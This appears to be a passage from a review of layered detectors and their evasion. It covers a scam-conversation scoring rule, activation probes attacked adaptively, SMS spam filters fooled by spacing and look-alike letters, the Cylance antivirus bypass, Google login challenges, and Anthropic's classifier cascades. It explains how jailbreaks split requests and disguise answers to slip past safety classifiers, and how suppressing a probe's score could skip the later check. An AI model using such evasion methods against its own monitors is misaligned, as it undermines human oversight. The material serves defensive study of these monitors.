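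A language model labels each turn of the conversation, and HRGuard adds up the weights of the labels. Asking for money under the cover of affection adds 5 points, and isolating someone from friends adds 3. Protective advice subtracts 1 point and an appropriate refusal subtracts 4. If r is the score of the current turn, the running total is

c_new = max(0, 0.85 × c_old + r).

HRGuard refuses and ends the conversation if a turn scores at least 5, the running total reaches 6, or a hard trigger fires. For example, a turn that scores 3 and a following turn that scores 4 are both below the single-turn limit, but they bring the running total to 0.85 × 3 + 4 = 6.55, so HRGuard ends the conversation.

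The design deals with two of the problems described in the theory of soft terms. Asking for money scores exactly the 5 points needed to block, but the two negative weights could cancel those points. A hard trigger on the same label blocks regardless of the score. Because the running total can't fall below zero, a user can't build up credit with innocent messages before making a harmful request.

Tan and colleagues tested how much each part contributed, using 1,000 five-turn conversations. The user was an attacker in half of them and a possible victim asking for help in the other half. HRGuard had access to each user's role and did not act on the victims' conversations, so it could intervene in at most about 50% of the total.

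| Model behind the assistant | Hard triggers only | Turn score, running total or all parts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 43.7% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 47.2% | 49.0% |

The turn score alone, the running total alone and the complete rule gave identical results. Hard triggers alone intervened slightly less often, in 91% of the attackers' conversations on Llama-3.2-3B against 99% for the others. The parts were largely redundant because attackers' turns typically scored 13 to 15 points, far above the limit of 5. The running total is meant to catch slow manipulation in small steps, but these conversations contained too little of it to test the total. Tan and colleagues estimated the figures by applying each version of the rule to turns they had already labelled, and no attacker tried to stay below the limits.

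Information about the user's role also made the task easier. When HRGuard treated all users alike, it caught the same attackers but wrongly blocked 7.6% of the victims' conversations on Llama-3.2-3B and 5.2% on DeepSeek-v4-pro.

#### A gate before the answer and a gate after it

Tan and colleagues applied the rule to the user's messages before the assistant replied, to the assistant's replies, or to both. Without HRGuard, an average of 79% of attackers' conversations across eight models ended with harmful help. Checking the messages reduced this to 13%, and checking the replies reduced it to 10%. But each check failed almost completely with one model. Checking messages left 73% of these conversations harmful with Llama-3.1-8B, and checking replies left 80% harmful with Qwen2.5-14B. With both checks, none of the attackers' 4,000 conversations ended with harmful help.

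The two failures may have been technical, since Tan and colleagues suspect that the scoring of replies was sensitive to the particular transcripts. GPT-4o-mini both scored the turns and judged the outcomes. As an alternative judge, Qwen2.5-7B found harmful help in 9% of all unprotected conversations, while GPT-4o-mini found it in 41%. Qwen2.5-7B still found less harm with HRGuard than without, but a third judge, the small Llama-3.2-3B, found more, apparently because it misclassified refusals as harmful answers.

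### A gate on the model's internal state

HRGuard's labels come from text that the user writes or prompts the assistant to write, and gates that read attacker-written text have also failed under adaptive attack. On Vicuna, an adaptive attack also defeated a probe on the model's internal activations, which might have been harder to fool because the attacker can't write activations directly. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in plain form, but none of 300 after the attack adapted to it.

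Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, obtained a better result with Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model. It carries earlier text forward in a compressed state and updates that state word by word. Vicuna is a transformer, the most common design, in which each word can draw directly on all earlier ones. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe to recognise harmful requests and used it as the only gate. When the probe fires, the system pushes the model's activations towards refusal for the whole answer.

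On Falcon-Mamba, the gate reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 98% to 5%. When an attacker optimised 100 prompts against the gate, all of them still set off the probe, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 15% without the gate. The same kind of adaptive attack weakened the probe on a transformer.

Returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired worked as well as pushing the activations, so the security of this gate depends entirely on its detector.

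The difference between the two types of model may not come from their design alone. Bosco and Srinivasan trained their probe on harmful and harmless requests in the same disguises, to stop it from reacting to the disguise itself, and a probe trained differently might not have withstood the attack. The adaptive attack was also weak on Falcon-Mamba even without a gate, succeeding only 15% of the time. On Vicuna, the attack that got past the probe every time succeeded 74% of the time when there was no probe.

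## Observations of deployed systems

Deployed detectors face attackers who want money or access, mixed with harmless traffic in realistic proportions, and the people who set their thresholds have to deal with customers' complaints. In other ways, field evidence is weaker than experimental evidence, because a company rarely runs two rules side by side on the same attacks, can count only the attacks it notices, and seldom publishes weights or thresholds that attackers could use. Outsiders can usually test a product only as customers, by sending it inputs and recording the verdicts.

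### Spam filters for text messages

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three spam-filtering phone apps and three online services that check any text a customer submits. They sent messages to the apps from a new SIM card, so the filters had to judge the text without any record of the sender. The products were real, but the traffic was artificial because the researchers acted as the spammers and made half of the test messages spam.

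| Product | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 92% | 4.1% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 73% | 7.9% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 76% | 13.0% |
| SpamHunter (service) | 15% | 7.9% |
| OOPSpam (service) | 31% | 0.5% |
| Plino (service) | 83% | 65.0% |

The services did badly partly because their makers designed them for e-mail and general text.

The team then altered 300 spam messages while keeping them readable, and sent them to the apps but not to the services. The apps had detected 79% to 90% of the original messages. Extra spaces inside words reduced detection to 47% to 55%, and look-alike letters from other alphabets reduced it to 40% to 43%. Salman and colleagues checked that the look-alike letters survive delivery to a phone. Another trick from the research literature did not survive, so its success in the laboratory is little evidence of how well it would work in text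 messages.

#### Three ways of voting

An alteration that evades one model may not evade another, so the researchers also tested whether combining the votes of several models, which they ran themselves, would work better. The table shows the results for the best three of seven freely available spam models and for all seven. The researchers published false positive rates only for the any-alarm rule.

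| Models and rule | Original spam detected | With extra spaces | With look-alike letters | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, any-alarm | 98% | 75% | 45% | 0.8% |
| Three, majority | 96% | 57% | 35% | – |
| Three, all-alarm | 80% | 45% | 28% | – |
| Seven, any-alarm | 100% | 95% | 83% | 13.9% |
| Seven, majority | 97% | 57% | 25% | – |
| Seven, all-alarm | 78% | 25% | 8% | – |

Adding models helped the any-alarm rule against altered messages and hurt the all-alarm rule, as the theory predicts. But the seven-model any-alarm rule blocked 13.9% of legitimate messages. If one message in ten were spam, more than half of the messages it blocked would be legitimate.

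Almost all of these false positives come from one model, which flags 13.0% of legitimate messages by itself. By the union bound, the other six together flag at most 2.5%. The random forest caused the same problem in the malware experiment. Salman and colleagues describe the false positives of the stricter rules as often near zero, and the seven models' individual rates support this. The all-alarm rule cannot flag more legitimate messages than the model with the lowest rate, which flags 0.2%. The majority rule needs four votes, at least three of them from the six models with few false positives, so its rate is at most a third of 2.5%, or about 0.8%.

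The team also trained seven models of its own, but the published false positive rates conflict. The individual rates add up to 6.4%, yet the reported rate for raising an alarm when any of the seven does is 11.4%. If the models and settings were the same, the combined rate could not exceed the sum of the individual rates (the union bound).

Retraining one model worked better than any vote. BERT, a language model that the team had trained to recognise spam, detected 41% of the messages with look-alike letters. After retraining on examples of every alteration, it detected 99.5%, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. The 99.5% may be too high, because the paper is inconsistent about whether those examples came from the training or the test messages. A version retrained on only two other kinds of alteration detected 80%. Adding two more models to that version under an any-alarm rule raised detection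 to 89%, with 2.9% false positives. Voting therefore helped most against a trick that the training had not covered. The team reported no attack designed to beat a whole group of models at once.

### Harmless evidence in an antivirus product

In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that harmless content could offset a malicious verdict in Cylance PROTECT, a commercial product that used a neural network to classify programs. According to the CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an attacker could append certain text strings to a malicious file without changing its malicious code, and the product would probably mistake the file for a harmless one.

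The strings added to the malware came from a video game. SC Media reported that Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps because they were causing false positives. A whitelist that accepts only exact copies would not have helped the attacker, because adding a few strings to malware does not make it a copy of an approved file. In Cylance's model, however, resemblance to the game acted like a large negative weight, and any file could gain that resemblance by including the strings.

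Estimates of how often the trick worked vary. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers' own figures of 100% for the ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384. The public notice gives about 85%, while Cylance reported 50% in its internal tests and disputed the description of the bypass as universal. Even 50% is far higher than Canale's result with MalConv, where appending harmless bytes got at most 1% of malware files past the model. How well padding works seems to depend on how much the model relies on harmless evidence that is easy to copy.

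Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July 2019 and deployed a fix three days later. It added controls to detect manipulated features before they could affect the score, strengthened the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features easiest to tamper with. These changes resemble remedies from the theory of soft terms, such as limiting how much one kind of evidence can contribute.

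Cylance said it had fully fixed the vulnerability. CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It argued by analogy with image-recognition neural networks, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files restricts attackers more than the structure of images does. It advised customers to add a separate layer of detection, for example on the mail server, and developers to keep using traditional signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

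### A score that decides who must prove their identity

When someone tries to log in to a Google account, a risk engine considers signals such as the reputation of the device and network address. If the login looks suspicious, Google asks for a second proof of identity, called a challenge. The challenge is a hard gate, and Google relies on it rather than on the risk score to keep hijackers out. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) explain in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* that blocking every suspicious login would lock out many customers who had only travelled or bought a new phone.

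The team identified challenges that Google had given to real hijackers: 300,000 to bots, about 51,000 to phishers who had stolen a password, and 453 to attackers who had singled out a particular victim. The table shows how often each type of challenge kept them out, and omits figures with a margin of error above 10 percentage points. The last column gives the share of challenges that users passed when they logged in from an unfamiliar device and network. Nearly all of these users were probably legitimate.

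| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Passed by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap a prompt on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup e-mail address | 100% | 92% | – | 5% |
| Name the backup e-mail address | 73% | 68% | – | 66% |
| Name the registered phone number | – | 26% | – | 65% |
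| Name the place of the last login | – | 10% | – | 77% |

The gates in the last two rows barely work against phishers because a fake login page can collect a phone number or a location along with the password. A code sent to the phone is harder to steal, but some attackers tricked victims into passing it on. The prompt did better, probably because it also shows where the login is coming from, which can alert the victim. The signals hardest to fake were often the ones honest users struggled to provide.

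These figures do not show how a required proof compares with risk scoring alone, because the risk engine had already flagged every login in the table and the study had no group for which Google relied only on the score. Challenges were also not assigned at random. Google picks the strongest one that an account's owner should be able to pass, so people who were asked for a location generally had no registered phone.

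Doerfler and colleagues report that Google's whole system, including logins that received no challenge, blocked over 99.99% of attempts by bots and 92% of attacks that began with phishing. The bot figure is probably too high, because the team identified bots with a detector that also feeds the risk engine.

Google could require a challenge at every login instead of relying on the score, but this would inconvenience many more people. Google (2019) reported that 38% of users in one experiment did not have access to their phone when challenged. In the study, 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their account within a short time. A false positive from the risk engine therefore usually delays honest users rather than making them lose their account, so Google can treat more logins as suspicious than it could reasonably block.

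### Cascades

A cascade applies the same idea to two detectors. A cheap detector examines every input and passes suspicious ones to a more expensive detector, which decides whether to block them. If the cheap detector costs c₁ per input, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap one escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost per input is

c₁ + e × c₂.

A cascade's detection rate is the share of attacks that the lightweight first detector escalates multiplied by the share of those that the final decision blocks. If the first detector escalates 95% of attacks, the cascade can't detect more than 95%, even if the more compute-intensive second detector is perfect. An attacker can therefore get through by fooling the first detector alone, just as fooling one detector is enough under an all-alarm rule. Designers reduce this risk by giving the first detector a low threshold. This uses more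 compute but need not cause many more refusals, because the second stage can clear the harmless inputs.

#### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built for its Claude models to detect attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All the authors work at Anthropic, and the results below are the company's own figures.

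Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers evaded both by scattering a harmful request across a harmless-looking text and telling the model to disguise its answer. Each classifier received only part of the exchange, so neither had enough evidence to flag it. Anthropic replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The new classifier cost more to run, so Anthropic then built two cascades to reduce the cost.

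In the first cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a classifier three times its size. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The newer cascade replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The model has already produced these activations, so the probe adds almost no compute. It escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, so the newer cascade uses an average of 0.055 units. This is about one eighth of the first cascade's compute, which matches the reduction Anthropic reports.

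For each system, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for attacks that would work on eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of them, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
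| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The newer system clearly costs less, but its improvement in security is less certain. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would reveal one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

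These testers could adapt to the defence, unlike the attackers in most other comparisons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest cascade, and none found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Testers in the bounty programme had also found no such attack on the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The refusal rate of 0.050%, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 0.38% it reported for an earlier version, but the cascade of two classifiers refused slightly less, at 0.036%. These rates include correct refusals of attacks, so they are not false positive rates. They also can't show the detection rate on real traffic, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed.

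#### How the probe and the classifier share the decision

When the probe escalates an exchange, the classifier does not decide alone. The system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier,

where both readings are logits, meaning the logarithm of the estimated odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe reads 3 and the classifier −4, the total is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so the classifier's confidence that the exchange is harmless cancels the probe's alarm. Neither signal has a veto, because logits have no lower limit.

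The probe has more influence than the weights suggest. If its reading stays below the escalation threshold, the system never runs the classifier on the exchange, and when the classifier does run, a high probe reading can still outweigh a low classifier reading. An attacker who could reliably keep the probe's reading below the threshold would therefore not need to evade the classifier. The seven-safeguard study showed that an adaptive attack can defeat a probe on a small model, though that probe had a different design.

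Anthropic combined the signals because they make different mistakes. It tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of classifiers did. The two classifiers' scores also correlated more closely with each other than with the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier.

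OpenAI also uses a cascade, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage checks the topic, for example whether a conversation concerns biology. A topic filter doesn't have to recognise an attack, but it can miss a request whose subject the attacker has disguised.

### One judge or a weighted mixture

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, protects public-service chatbots with a language model that judges whether a prompt is an attack. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tests whether several such judges do better than one. The test set contains 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic, selected to include some that resemble attacks, and 159 attacks produced by an automated search. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the paper's published precision and recall.

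| Judge | Detection rate | False positive rate | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (in use) | 87% | 3.9% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 4.8% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 1.9% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79% | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 3.6% | 5.9 |

Each judge gives a verdict and its confidence, which the system converts into a score from 0 (certainly harmless) to 1 (certainly an attack). A mixture combines several judges' scores into one weighted score. Le and colleagues searched for the best weights and threshold on four-fifths of the prompts and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times so that every prompt was tested once. They measured performance by F1, which is 1 for a judge that makes no errors and falls as missed attacks and false alarms increase.

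GPT-5.1 was the best single judge, with an F1 of 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised this to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901. Together, these additions meant only about six fewer errors among the 929 prompts. Most mixtures did not help. Only four of the ten pairs beat their better member, two of the ten groups of three beat their best pair, and none of the five groups of four beat its best group of three.

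With so few attacks to learn from, a search over weights and thresholds can easily overfit the training prompts, and each extra judge adds another weight to fit. A judge's contribution also depends on which other judges it is combined with. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the lowest F1 of the five judges, yet adding it to GPT-5.1 helped slightly, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash did not.

F1 also does not show what share of flagged prompts would be attacks when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 17% of the prompts GPT-5.1 flagged would be attacks, compared with 2% for the judge in use. Both figures may be higher in practice, because the test deliberately included harmless prompts that look suspicious. The published F1 scores for the mixtures do not show whether they improved by catching more attacks or by raising fewer false alarms.

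GovTech uses the single Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite judge because a chatbot's users are waiting for an answer. The judges in a mixture work in parallel, so the mixture takes as long as its slowest judge, nearly six seconds for the best group of three. Le and colleagues suggest the pair of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini for labelling data offline, where speed matters less. The automated search optimised its attacks against the chatbots, not the judges, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture would be harder to fool than a single judge if attackers targeted the judges.
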